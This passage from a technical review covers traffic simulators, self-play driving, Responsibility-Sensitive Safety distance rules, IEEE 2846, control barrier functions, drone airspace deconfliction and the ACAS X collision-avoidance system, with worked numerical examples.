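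Driving in the same simulators is still poor by human standards. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two simulators with scores of about 0.76, roughly 5% of the simulated road users evaluated collided and 12.5% left the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an estimate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres for human drivers in San Francisco, or about one in 370,000 eight-second stretches at 30 km/h. Busy scenes and labelling errors can't explain a gap that large.

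Wang and colleagues attribute some of the bad driving to the recordings, because the sensors on one car miss whatever is hidden or far away. If the driver ahead brakes for an obstacle that the recording car can't detect, that driver appears to stop for no reason, and the simulator learns to reproduce unexplained stops. They add a second program that has access to the whole scene and gives a lower score to unreasonable movements before the simulator makes them. This reduced collisions by 31% and traffic violations by 33%, but the simulated drivers are still far more dangerous than real ones.

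### Near-collisions and crashes

A simulator can match average speeds and gaps without matching the rare moments that matter for safety. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested this at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They simulated the morning rush hour at each junction with a learned model and with SUMO, a standard simulator whose cars follow fixed rules, and compared the results with police crash records from 2021 to 2023.

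The simulations were far too short to count crashes directly, so the researchers looked at *conflicts*, moments when two vehicles would soon collide if neither changed course. They then used *extreme value theory*, a set of methods for estimating rare events from less rare ones. It takes conflicts in which the time to collision falls below some limit $c$, fits a curve to how far below it they fall, and extends the curve to zero seconds, which is a crash. With a fitted scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$, the chance that such a conflict becomes a crash is

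$$R=\left(1+\frac{\xi c}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Predictions based on the learned model's conflicts were consistent with the police records. SUMO's conflicts did not allow a meaningful prediction, but Liu and colleagues used its default driver settings and suspect that calibrating it to each junction would have helped. Predictions based on the learned model's simulated crashes were poor. The model had learned from many near-collisions but hardly any crashes.

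So for ordinary traffic at these junctions, the near-collisions were realistic enough to be useful. But the extrapolation to crashes is sensitive to small changes in $\sigma$. With a limit of 1.5 seconds and a shape of −0.1 (both invented), about one conflict in 9,500 becomes a crash if $\sigma$ is 0.25, and about one in 1,000 if it is 0.30. The average conflict in the second case is only a twentieth of a second closer to a collision, which would barely change a general realism score.

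So a high score in Waymo's challenge doesn't show that a simulator's near-collisions are accurate. SUMO scored 0.653 in 2024, not very far below SMART's 0.74, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). One way to improve simulators is to learn from crashes directly. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses data on how people responded in real collisions, mostly by braking. It reports that its simulated drivers match the timing and force of that braking better than earlier methods do.

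### Traffic that learns by practising

In *self-play*, copies of the software learn to drive among one another by trial and error, without recordings of people. They learn from *rewards*, which are points for arriving and penalties for colliding. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic improves along with the software, so the software practises in harder situations without anyone having to write them.

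Gigaflow, a simulator that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple, uses one small neural network to control every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each of 38,400 simulated worlds. These road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Each has its own randomly chosen rewards, so some strongly prioritise safety, others tend to run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic. No road user can observe another's rewards or destination, so the network has to cope with drivers whose habits it can't know in advance.

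The software trained in the Gigaflow simulator beat the best earlier software on three independent driving tests without training on any of them. It learned to merge from several lanes into one to pass an obstruction, but did so reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of simulated driving. In Gigaflow, the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. The researchers had made every car in that test put safety first, and all the cars were copies of one another, so the figure doesn't show how often one would crash among cars driven differently. The software scored 0.62 for realism. All the training and testing took place in simulation and left out most of the work of sensing.

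Attempts to follow Gigaflow have had mixed results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes cars trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to use them. The cars negotiated junctions without collisions, but they ignored stop signs, relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate, and did worse than Gigaflow on two standard tests. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training one car alone among simulated traffic and found no consistent advantage. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow moves pedestrians and cyclists by the same equations as cars, and instead trains each kind of road user with its own equations.

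Distelzweig and colleagues gave self-play a harder test by changing the traffic. The table gives scores out of 100 on their 1,000 busy scenes.

| Software under test | Among self-play cars | Among rule-following cars | Among SMART's cars | Among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 38.8 |
| Trained by imitation (SMART) | 33.3 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Predicts first, then plans | 29.1 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

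The self-play driver beat SMART by 26 points in traffic made up of its own copies, but by about one point among replayed human drivers. It almost never caused a collision with copies of itself but caused about ten times as many with rule-following cars, and training it for longer did not close the gap. It also lost to the predict-first planner in every kind of traffic on a second set of 1,000 randomly chosen, mostly routine scenes. A developer could make any of the three look good by choosing the traffic used in the test.

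A small amount of recorded human driving seems to help self-play cars considerably. Cornelisse and colleagues gave their cars a reward of plus one for arriving and minus one for colliding or leaving the road. This reward doesn't favour human conventions, just as the merge game doesn't favour one equilibrium. They then fitted a small imitation model to 30 minutes of recorded driving and penalised the self-play cars for straying from what it would do. Among replayed humans, the cars caused collisions in 0.7% of scenes, down from 2.1% without the penalty. The figure for SMART, which used 52 days of recordings, was 1.6%. However, the penalised cars left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%.

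That fits the earlier result from Singapore, where separately trained cars that had all started from human driving worked well together. However, the humans in Cornelisse and colleagues' test were replays, so although the cars learned to stay out of people's way, the test can't show whether people would have understood the cars.

### When people change their behaviour

These simulators either learn from past traffic or use no traffic data, so they can't show how drivers will adapt as driverless cars become common. Researchers can at least use the merge game to get an idea of what to look for.

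Suppose that a share $s$ of all cars are driverless and always yield, and that human drivers can't tell which cars these are. Humans now meet fewer cars that might go, so going becomes more attractive. They settle at the probability $q$ of going for which $(1-s)\,q=3/103$. When half the cars are driverless, humans go 5.8% of the time, twice as often as before, and when two of them meet, both go in one of every 295 meetings instead of one in 1,200. Only a quarter of meetings are now between two humans, so the rate over all meetings is still one in 1,200. In this model the driverless cars never collide, but they don't reduce the overall collision rate because human drivers respond by going more often.

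If human drivers can recognise driverless cars, as they can recognise a Waymo by its roof sensors, they treat one another as before but go ahead of every driverless car. Collisions fall as driverless cars replace human drivers, but a driverless car merges only when nobody is near. The maker could fix this by having the car insist on going in slightly more than 3% of meetings. Drivers who had learned about this would then do better to yield, but the car would risk a collision whenever it insisted against a driver who had not.

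People don't compute equilibria, and many would yield out of courtesy or fear, so the size of these effects is unknown. Their direction is plausible enough to make them worth measuring. A company could compare how often people cut in front of its cars in cities it entered years ago and in cities it has just entered, although the cities will differ in other ways too. If the rate is rising, a simulator fitted to the company's first year of recordings is out of date, and so are the test results from it.

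### Choosing a model

The right model depends on what the engineer wants to find out.

| Question | Model | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Does the car detect and recognise what was there? | Replay | That the car stays close to the recorded path |
| Does a small change of speed grow along a lane? | Linear car-following equations | That the disturbance really is small |
| Could two designs settle on different conventions? | A game with a few actions | Whether the answer survives other payoffs |
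| Can the car handle ordinary busy traffic? | A learned simulator | How often the background cars hit one another |
| How many crashes should a junction expect? | Conflicts from a learned simulator | Crash records from similar junctions |
| Can the car cope with unfamiliar drivers? | Several kinds of traffic, including separately trained self-play cars | That the car did not train with any of them |
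| Will today's results hold in three years? | A game, for the direction of change only | Field data, every few months |

Speed also limits which simulator an engineer can use. Liu and colleagues designed their learned simulator for stretches of up to 20 seconds, and it took about ten hours to simulate one hour at one junction. Gigaflow runs 360,000 times faster than real time, but its drivers are less realistic. An engineer who wants to search millions of situations for failures will probably have to use something like Gigaflow. They would then rerun the worst cases in a slower, more realistic simulator to find out which of them a human driver would have prevented.

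## Setting the rules that road vehicles assume and keep

A simulator can show engineers how other drivers might respond, but they still have to decide which responses the car may assume. A car that assumed nothing about other drivers could not drive in traffic, because any lorry in the next lane might swerve into it. Human drivers rely on one another to brake reasonably, stay in their lanes and stop at red lights. Designers of driverless cars have tried to state these expectations precisely enough to prove things about them.

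### Promises with conditions

An *assume-guarantee contract* is a promise that holds only as long as others stay within stated limits. For example, it might guarantee that a car never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared.

A collection of such promises doesn't automatically make traffic safe. Somebody has to check four things:

1. Each vehicle can keep its promise whenever the others stay within the limits, even if several neighbours make demands on it at once.
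2. Whatever one vehicle assumes about another, the other has promised.
3. The vehicles start in a safe state, and none of them can be the first to break its promise.
4. The promises together rule out every outcome on the list of unacceptable ones.

In the earlier crash between two cars with different brakes, the second check fails. Car A's developer had in effect assumed that no car would brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, but car B's developer had not promised that car B would stay within that limit.

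The third check prevents circular excuses. If each car's guarantee depends on the other's, both cars could break their guarantees at the same moment, and each violation would excuse the other. The usual remedy is to make each vehicle's next action depend only on what the others have done so far. If every vehicle has complied up to now, every vehicle must also comply in the next instant, and the same reasoning applies to each instant after that.

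A drawback of contracts, Li and colleagues point out, is that they commit everyone in advance to one way of resolving conflicts. This is awkward when some of the traffic, such as human drivers, was on the road before anyone wrote the contract.

### The five rules of RSS

The best-known contract for road traffic is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted to turn the legal duty of care, which requires drivers to be reasonably careful, into formulas that a computer can check.

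| Rule | What it requires of a car |
|---|---|
| Do not hit anyone from behind | Keep a distance that allows for hard braking ahead |
| Do not cut in recklessly | Move across only if the car behind will have a safe distance |
| Treat right of way as given, not taken | Brake for a car stuck in the junction, even on a green light |
| Be careful where the view is limited | Allow for hidden road users moving at plausible speeds |
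| Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another | Brake or swerve to make up for someone else's mistake |

A situation is *dangerous* in RSS when two cars are too close both along the road and across it. Cars driving side by side are too close along the road, but the situation is not dangerous while they keep enough sideways distance.

The *proper response* is what each car must do once a situation becomes dangerous, and it depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If a car has come too close to the one in front, it may do anything during a short response time except accelerate beyond a set limit. It must then brake at a guaranteed rate or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The car in front may drive as it likes, as long as it never brakes harder than a set maximum. If a car has instead drifted too close to one alongside, it must stop drifting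 towards it.

### The following distance

The safe following distance allows for the worst behaviour that the contract permits. The car ahead brakes as hard as it may. The follower accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only at the guaranteed rate. The required gap is

$$d=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right),$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ the hardest acceleration during that time, $b_{\min}$ the follower's guaranteed braking and $b_{\max}$ the worst braking ahead.

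Suppose, for illustration, that two cars are both travelling at 20 metres per second. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more. The car ahead could brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the follower covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second before it starts braking, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 metres, so the follower must keep a gap of at least 40.4 metres.

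The same kind of rule solves the problem of unlike brakes. Car A reacts in 0.9 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, while car B, ahead of it, brakes at 8. Car A therefore needs a gap of $18+33.3-25=26.3$ metres instead of the 20 it had. With the distance rule, both cars can stay on the road, and neither developer has to test with the other's car. If A might also accelerate at 2 metres per second squared before reacting, the full formula gives 33.4 metres.

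Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, proves the formula step by step and notes that the proof depends on $b_{\min}$ being smaller than $b_{\max}$. Suppose a designer sets $b_{\max}$ to 2 metres per second squared for a lorry that can brake no harder than that. The lorry is travelling at 10 metres per second, and the car behind it is travelling at 20 and can brake at 8. With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives a distance of 12.8 metres. That is enough to put the car's stopping point behind the lorry's, but the car closes by up to 17.5 metres while both are still moving, so it would hit the lorry at a relative speed of 7.5 metres per second. Keeping $b_{\max}$ at 8 or more for every vehicle ahead avoids the problem.

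### Why nobody collides if everyone complies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there will be no collisions if every road user follows the rules. Any two cars that start at a safe distance must enter a dangerous situation before they can touch, and when they enter it they still have just enough room for the proper response. They therefore either regain a safe distance or stop before touching, and the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous situation.

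The proof extends to many cars because a car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest. Every response along the road is an upper limit on acceleration, so the responses can't contradict one another. They could if the rules also told a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because a car with a braking vehicle in front and a fast one behind would have to brake and accelerate at once.

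*Algorithmic Ethics (2021)* objected that the original paper did not state its rules in formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences rigorously. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) have since done part of this work in *Slow Down, Move Over*. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that cars following RSS along a lane do not collide, whether they travel in the same direction or approach head-on. They also derived monitors that detect when a real car or its surroundings no longer match the model, and the proof therefore no longer applies.

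Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, extended the proofs to a car turning across oncoming traffic. This case is hard to work out by hand because so many interactions are possible, so their software derives the conditions for a safe turn automatically. In their experiments, the resulting rule was safe without being too cautious. Junctions need separate rules. Haydon and colleagues cite a report that an autopilot in the driving simulator CARLA behaved dangerously at a junction while a published RSS library was supervising it. The library was essentially applying the following-distance rule, which doesn't address junctions.

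### Choosing the numbers

All these proofs leave open the parameter values, which determine how much traffic a road can carry. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time in the 20-metre-per-second example, assuming cars 5 metres long.

| Change | Required gap | Cars per hour in a lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 34.1 m | 1,840 |
| Guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
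| Worst braking ahead of 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| Car ahead could stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

The second row uses the values that Hasuo quotes as an example. The third row shows the most tempting change, but a car that guarantees braking at 6 has to brake that hard even on a wet road with worn tyres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their rules to avoid the overcautious driving that blocks traffic. They reject the idea that a careful car must never make anyone else adjust, because such a car could hardly ever change lane. But with the values in the first row, RSS is not much more permissive. A car merging at the speed of the traffic needs 40.4 metres both in front and behind, which makes a gap of about 86 metres including its own length. The car that froze on the slip road in the earlier example needed a gap of only 45 metres.

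At 30 metres per second, the first row's values require a gap of 79 metres, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that freeway drivers commonly leave much less than 45. They propose that regulators set the values, with different ones for people, robots and icy roads. Looser values for people would mean that more drivers comply with the rule, but would not shorten anyone's stopping distance.

Hasuo describes several ways to make the rules less restrictive. One extension lets a car swerve as well as brake, so it can follow more closely when the next lane is free. Another adjusts the balance between safety and progress as conditions change. Hasuo also suggests rules that take account of turn signals, because other drivers can reasonably make more allowance for a car that has indicated.

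### Road users who break the rules

The theorem assumes that everyone complies with the rules, which Haydon and colleagues defend as realistic. They argue that makers can build compliance into their cars and that pedestrians have to do very little to comply, such as not jumping onto a motorway. This is convincing for a fleet of driverless cars with the same parameters, but much less so for the human drivers around them, who would break the distance rule for much of a busy commute.

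RSS is meant to ensure that a compliant car will not be responsible for a crash. Its fifth rule also requires the car to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes where possible. RSS isn't meant to prevent every crash that others cause, because a car boxed in on all sides can't escape if the cars around it close in.

The difference matters when a car cuts in. In the first section's invented test, a slower car cut in 10 to 30 metres ahead of the vehicle under test. With the parameters used here, the gap would have to be at least 72 metres for the cut-in to be acceptable. Under RSS, the other driver would therefore be responsible in every run, including the 10-metre run that the vehicle failed. A developer who reported only the crashes for which its car was responsible would leave out some of the interactions that passengers most need the car to handle.

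RSS also allows the car in front to brake for no reason, at any time and at up to $b_{\max}$, so abrupt braking of the kind that led Zoox to recall its cars could comply with the distance rule. An assessor should therefore ask for records of all collisions and hard stops, whoever was at fault.

### Hidden cars and faulty sensors

A car that had to allow for every vehicle that might be behind a wall could never pull out of a side street. RSS therefore lets it assume that hidden road users move no faster than a set limit, and that the cars it can see respond properly to whatever they can see. If everyone complies, the proof still holds, because a car that hides two others from each other must itself keep a safe distance from both.

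When someone does not comply with these assumptions, a crash can have no clear culprit. Suppose a car follows another at 20 metres per second with the required gap of 40.4 metres. The leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary car, which is then about 45 metres from the follower. The follower would need 60 metres to stop if it began braking after half a second at the guaranteed 4 metres per second squared. It can avoid the crash only by braking much harder or, if the next lane is free, by swerving. If it can't do either, it isn't responsible under RSS, and the leader took no part in the collision.

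*Who is Responsible? (2024)* proposes a way to divide the blame in such cases. It calculates each vehicle's degree of responsibility by working out what would have happened if that vehicle had acted differently. The method has been tried in simulations of three safety violations from the US road safety regulator's files, but some of its proofs are unfinished. It could help an investigator after a crash, but it doesn't determine how much room a car should leave.

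Sensing errors affect the gap that the formula gives. If the car ahead is travelling at 18 metres per second but the sensors measure 20, the follower keeps a gap of only 40.4 metres when it needs 45.1. A designer who knows the largest likely error can add a margin for it, and Hasuo cites work on rules that tolerate such errors. A margin does not help if the sensors miss the car. For this case, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose having at least two independent sensing systems detect each object. The benefit depends on the systems failing independently, but heavy spray or low sun may blind both at once.

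### Using RSS to supervise other software

Proving that a learned driving system obeys RSS is very hard, so Hasuo recommends pairing it with a simpler controller. The learned system normally drives the car, while a decision module checks the RSS conditions. When a condition is about to fail, the module switches to the simpler controller, which carries out the proper response. The module switches back once the car is safe again.

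With this arrangement, the proof only has to cover the two simpler parts, whatever the learned software does. The protection covers only situations for which someone has written a rule, so a developer's safety case should list those situations and give the share of driving that falls outside them. Hasuo thinks rules are still worth adding one at a time, since a proved rule remains valid for decades. The basic controller can also be harsh, and a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared whenever its gap is slightly short may amplify disturbances down a line of traffic.

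Rules for avoiding collisions don't ensure that a car reaches its destination. All three cars in the Austin standoff could have obeyed RSS and stayed where they were. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement (2024)* gives a similar example of a car that has to pull over at a particular place on the hard shoulder but might never get there by following the original rules.

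Hasuo and colleagues' extension, *goal-aware RSS*, includes the destination in the proof. It uses statements of the form

$$\{A\}\;\alpha\;\{B\}:S.$$

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving (2023)* describes a method for applying RSS to complicated manoeuvres. The engineer shows that if condition $A$ holds at the start, the manoeuvre $\alpha$ will finish with the goal $B$ achieved, and the safety condition $S$ will hold throughout. For example, a car might have to cross two lanes and then stop in order to pull over. The engineer starts with the stop, works out what must be true before it, and makes that the goal of the last lane change, then repeats this for each earlier step back to the car's present state. Pulling over in this way would give a stronger basis for a minimal risk condition than stopping in the lane, provided that the hard shoulder is free and the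 other cars comply.

### What IEEE 2846 settles

Contracts between makers need a common list of assumptions, and a standard is the natural place for one. IEEE (2022) published standard 2846 in April 2022 and lists it as active. It specifies, for a set of driving scenarios, the minimum assumptions a developer must consider about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour. For example, a car-following model needs an assumption about how hard the car ahead might brake. Models such as RSS can use these assumptions, but the standard doesn't require RSS.

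According to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, errors of perception and prediction are outside the standard's scope, and compliance does not guarantee a safe system. Li and colleagues add that the standard doesn't specify how the developer's own car must behave or how to test for compliance. The standard also doesn't guarantee that two compliant cars will be safe together.

Choosing the values is a separate task, for which IEEE has published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321. Two developers could both follow the standard and still choose incompatible values. If car A's developer assumed that no car ahead brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, the distance rule would give car A a gap of only 18 metres, and car A would still hit car B. An assessor should therefore ask each developer for its values and check that no car exceeds the values the other developers assume.

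IEEE (2026) reported in May that an amendment to the standard, 2846a, adds scenarios and kinds of road user. The approved draft was already on sale, and the formal version was due over the summer. A claim of compliance should state which version it refers to. Eight companies vote in the working group, including Waymo and Zoox but not Tesla, whose cars share streets with theirs.

### Ranking the traffic rules

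RSS mainly addresses collisions, but a car also has to obey traffic law, and sometimes it can't obey every rule at once. Some researchers rank the rules by importance. The car compares its options on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only to break a tie.

Suppose a van blocks a lane beside a solid centre line. The car behind it can wait, or it can cross the line when the other side is clear. If "do not cross a solid line" ranks above "do not block traffic", the car waits for as long as the van is there, because in a strict ranking no amount of delay outweighs a more important rule. If the designer swaps the two rules, the car crosses the line.

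A ranking makes such choices visible, so a regulator or a court can argue about them. But one approach that Li and colleagues review assumes every vehicle follows the same ranking. An oncoming car whose developer ranked the solid-line rule first may not predict that another car will cross the line. Even identical rankings don't settle every conflict. If two cars meet on a narrow street and both are programmed to rank "do not reverse" above "keep moving", they will stay there until another rule, such as priority for the car going uphill, determines which one reverses.

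### Dividing the work of avoiding a collision

A *control barrier function* is a measure of how far a vehicle is from trouble, which its software must not let fall below zero. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, it could be the distance $D$ to the obstacle minus the car's stopping distance:

$$B=D-\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The software then limits how fast $B$ may shrink, by requiring $\dot B\ge-\alpha B$. The closer $B$ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. Working this through gives a limit on the car's acceleration $u$:

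$$u\le -b+\frac{\alpha b B}{v}.$$

For example, with $v=20$ metres per second, $b=4$ and $\alpha=1$ per second, the car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared when it is 80 metres from the obstacle. At 60 metres it must brake at 2 or more, and at 50 metres at 4. The barrier function gives a smoother ride than RSS, which does not restrict the car until it reaches the safe distance and then requires the guaranteed braking. It can also correct any planner's commands, because the software picks the permitted acceleration closest to the planner's choice.

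When two cars are moving, the barrier depends on what both do, so somebody has to decide how much each must contribute. Suppose two cars approach each other on a single-track road, 40 metres apart, and each can brake at 4 metres per second squared. If each may use half the gap to stop, both can travel at up to 12.6 metres per second. If each developer assumes that its own car may use 70% of the gap, both can travel at 15 metres per second. At that speed the cars need a total of 56 metres to stop, so they collide while each is still moving at 8 metres per second. If each developer assumes only 30%, the cars are safe but must slow to 9.8 metres per second, and 16 metres of road goes unused.

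RSS fixes each car's share of the work of avoiding a collision in advance by stating how hard it must brake, and a car on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. Designers of barrier functions usually have to write their own rule for sharing the work, which Li and colleagues warn becomes harder as the number of vehicles grows. Cautious shares slow every vehicle down, while tighter ones can leave a vehicle with requirements from several neighbours that it can't meet at the same time. Aviation avoids much of this negotiation by requiring every participant to follow one procedure for resolving conflicts.

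## Keeping drones apart from one another and from aircraft

When two airliners are on a collision course, equipment on board tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Most small delivery drones lack that equipment and have no crew on board. They also share low airspace with helicopters, crop dusters and gliders, some of which don't broadcast their positions.

The US Federal Aviation Administration expected the country's commercial drone fleet to pass one million by the end of 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. To keep these drones apart, operators combine three layers of protection. *Strategic deconfliction* compares flight plans before take-off so that no two drones reserve the same space at the same time. *Conformance monitoring* checks that each drone keeps to its plan. *Detect and avoid* is a drone's ability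 to sense other aircraft in flight and manoeuvre clear of them.

### Reserving space before take-off

In a hypothetical example, an operator plans to deliver a prescription five kilometres across a suburb with a drone flying at 20 metres per second. The operator sends the route to a *service provider*, a company that coordinates flights, though a large operator may act as its own provider. The provider turns the route into a chain of *four-dimensional volumes*, blocks of airspace each with a start and end time. Providers exchange these volumes under the technical standard ASTM F3548.

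Two flights conflict if a volume $V_1$, reserved from $s_1$ to $e_1$, and a volume $V_2$, reserved from $s_2$ to $e_2$, overlap in both space and time:

$$V_1\cap V_2\neq\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad\max(s_1,s_2)<\min(e_1,e_2).$$

Suppose the prescription flight needs the air above a crossroads from 10:02:00 to 10:03:20, but that space is already reserved for a lunch delivery from 10:03:00 to 10:04:20. The provider can move the prescription flight's take-off 20 seconds earlier or 140 seconds later, or choose another height or route.

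The reservations are long because wind and position errors make a drone's arrival time uncertain. A drone needs only 5 seconds to fly through a crossing 100 metres wide, but if each flight reserves the crossing for 80 seconds, at most 45 flights an hour can use it.

### When two providers hold different pictures

Two providers might look up the crossing at the same moment, find it free and both reserve it. Each would have checked correctly, but its information would have gone out of date before it finished making the reservation.

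F3548 prevents this with a shared index. For each area, the index lists which providers have plans there and a version number for each plan. It doesn't include the plans' details, which providers request from one another. A provider that wants to add a flight must submit the version numbers of all the plans it has checked. If a number is missing or out of date, the index rejects the entry, and the provider has to check again. In the example, the index accepts whichever plan arrives first and rejects the second, because the second provider's list doesn't include the first plan.

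The version numbers can't help if two providers interpret the same plan differently. For example, satellite receivers measure height from a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, which can differ from sea level by tens of metres. If one provider confuses the two, it may treat overlapping plans as separate. An assessor should give every provider the same set of test plans and compare the conflicts they report.

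The index also runs as several linked copies, which can lose contact with one another. A cautious design then refuses new flights wherever a copy can't confirm that its entries are current. This delays deliveries but prevents double bookings.

An index can't include a drone whose operator never filed a plan. In North Texas, where companies are testing shared traffic management on real deliveries, the FAA concluded that the industry could largely govern itself. According to GAO, the agency attributed this to the companies' commitment to follow a common standard. The result therefore doesn't show how well the scheme would work among operators who haven't made that commitment.

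### What each layer assumes about the others

Strategic deconfliction works only if drones stay inside their volumes. Under F3548, a provider whose drone strays must mark the flight as nonconforming and alert the other affected providers. If the drone can't return to its plan, the provider publishes new volumes for where it may go.

These alerts take time. Suppose a gust pushes a drone out of its volume at 5 metres per second, the alert takes 5 seconds to reach a neighbouring operator, and the neighbour's drone needs another 5 seconds to respond. By then, the stray drone is 50 metres outside its volume. Either the plans must leave that much space between volumes, or the drones must be able to avoid one another in flight.

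| Layer | What it assumes | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deconfliction | Every flight is in the index, and drones keep to their volumes | A helicopter, a crane or a drone with no plan |
| Conformance monitoring | The drone measures its position correctly and can report it | A lost link, or a false satellite position |
| Detect and avoid | The other aircraft is detectable, and there is free space to move into | A silent glider, or crowded air on every side |

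US drone operators detect other aircraft mainly through ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft broadcasts its position from satellite navigation, height and speed at least once a second. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drones to fly beyond their operators' sight, most of them for operations that used an ADS-B receiver. In some of these operations the drone turns away from other aircraft by itself, while in others a person at a control centre has to direct it.

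ADS-B can't detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. People GAO interviewed said the alternatives have drawbacks too: cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic noise, and ground radar is hard to move. Adding sensors also makes a drone heavier, and so more dangerous if it hits something.

Drones generally can't use ADS-B to detect one another either. US rules prohibit or limit its use by certain drones, partly because so many transmitters could saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft need. Drones do broadcast an identification signal, Remote ID, but one study found that its range varies greatly between devices that all meet the FAA's standard. Planning therefore mostly separates drones from other drones, and detection mostly separates them from crewed aircraft, so the three layers back one another up less than one might expect.

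All three layers also use satellite positions. Jamming could push a drone off its route, corrupt its position reports and disable ADS-B at the same time, so multiplying the three layers' failure rates in a safety argument would greatly underestimate the risk of all three failing together.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Airliners carry a more developed form of in-flight avoidance, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which dates from the 1970s. The FAA developed the ACAS X family to succeed it. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes the version for large aircraft. This version issues *advisories* to the pilot to change or keep the aircraft's vertical speed, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", but never to turn.

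The system looks up scores in a table that engineers calculated in advance. The score of an advisory $a$ in a situation $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward or penalty, and $P$ is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next. The last term assumes the system will again choose the best advisory at the next step. A near-collision carries a large penalty. Every advisory also carries a small one, because pilots come to distrust a system that interrupts them too often.

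Suppose the penalties are 10,000 for a near-collision and 10 for an advisory (invented figures). If the chance of a near-collision is 0.05% with no advisory and 0.01% with an advisory to climb, staying silent scores −5 and advising a climb scores −11, so the system stays silent. If the chances are 0.5% and 0.05%, the scores are −50 and −15, so the system advises a climb.

In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft, interpolates between the nearest entries in the table and picks the advisory with the highest score.

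### Agreeing on opposite directions

Two aircraft that both climb to avoid each other may still collide. To prevent this, TCAS and ACAS X coordinate the aircraft by radio. The first to choose a direction sends the other a restriction, such as not to pass above it, and the other then chooses only among compatible advisories. If both choose the same direction at the same instant, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a unique number assigned to each aircraft, reverses its choice. This arbitrary difference breaks a tie that two identical cars at a merge could not break by reasoning alone.

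The procedure covers only those who take part in it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the on-board systems advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the on-board system, so both aircraft descended. They collided 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

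The aircraft could have avoided each other if both crews had obeyed their on-board systems, because one would have climbed and the other descended. The controller's instruction could also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev would have descended below it. Jeannin and colleagues attribute the collision to the conflict between the on-board systems' advice and the controller's. The on-board systems had coordinated correctly, but the controller's screen did not show their advisories. International rules now require crews to follow the on-board system when it conflicts with the controller's instructions.

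A delivery drone can receive conflicting commands. For example, its avoidance software may turn it left while a remote pilot commands a right turn and a service provider sends a new route. The operator has to decide in advance which command prevails, and every person or system that can issue one needs information about what the drone is already doing.

### What the proof of ACAS X covers

Because the score table was too large to verify directly, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which obeying it always prevents a near-collision. The aviation industry defines a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

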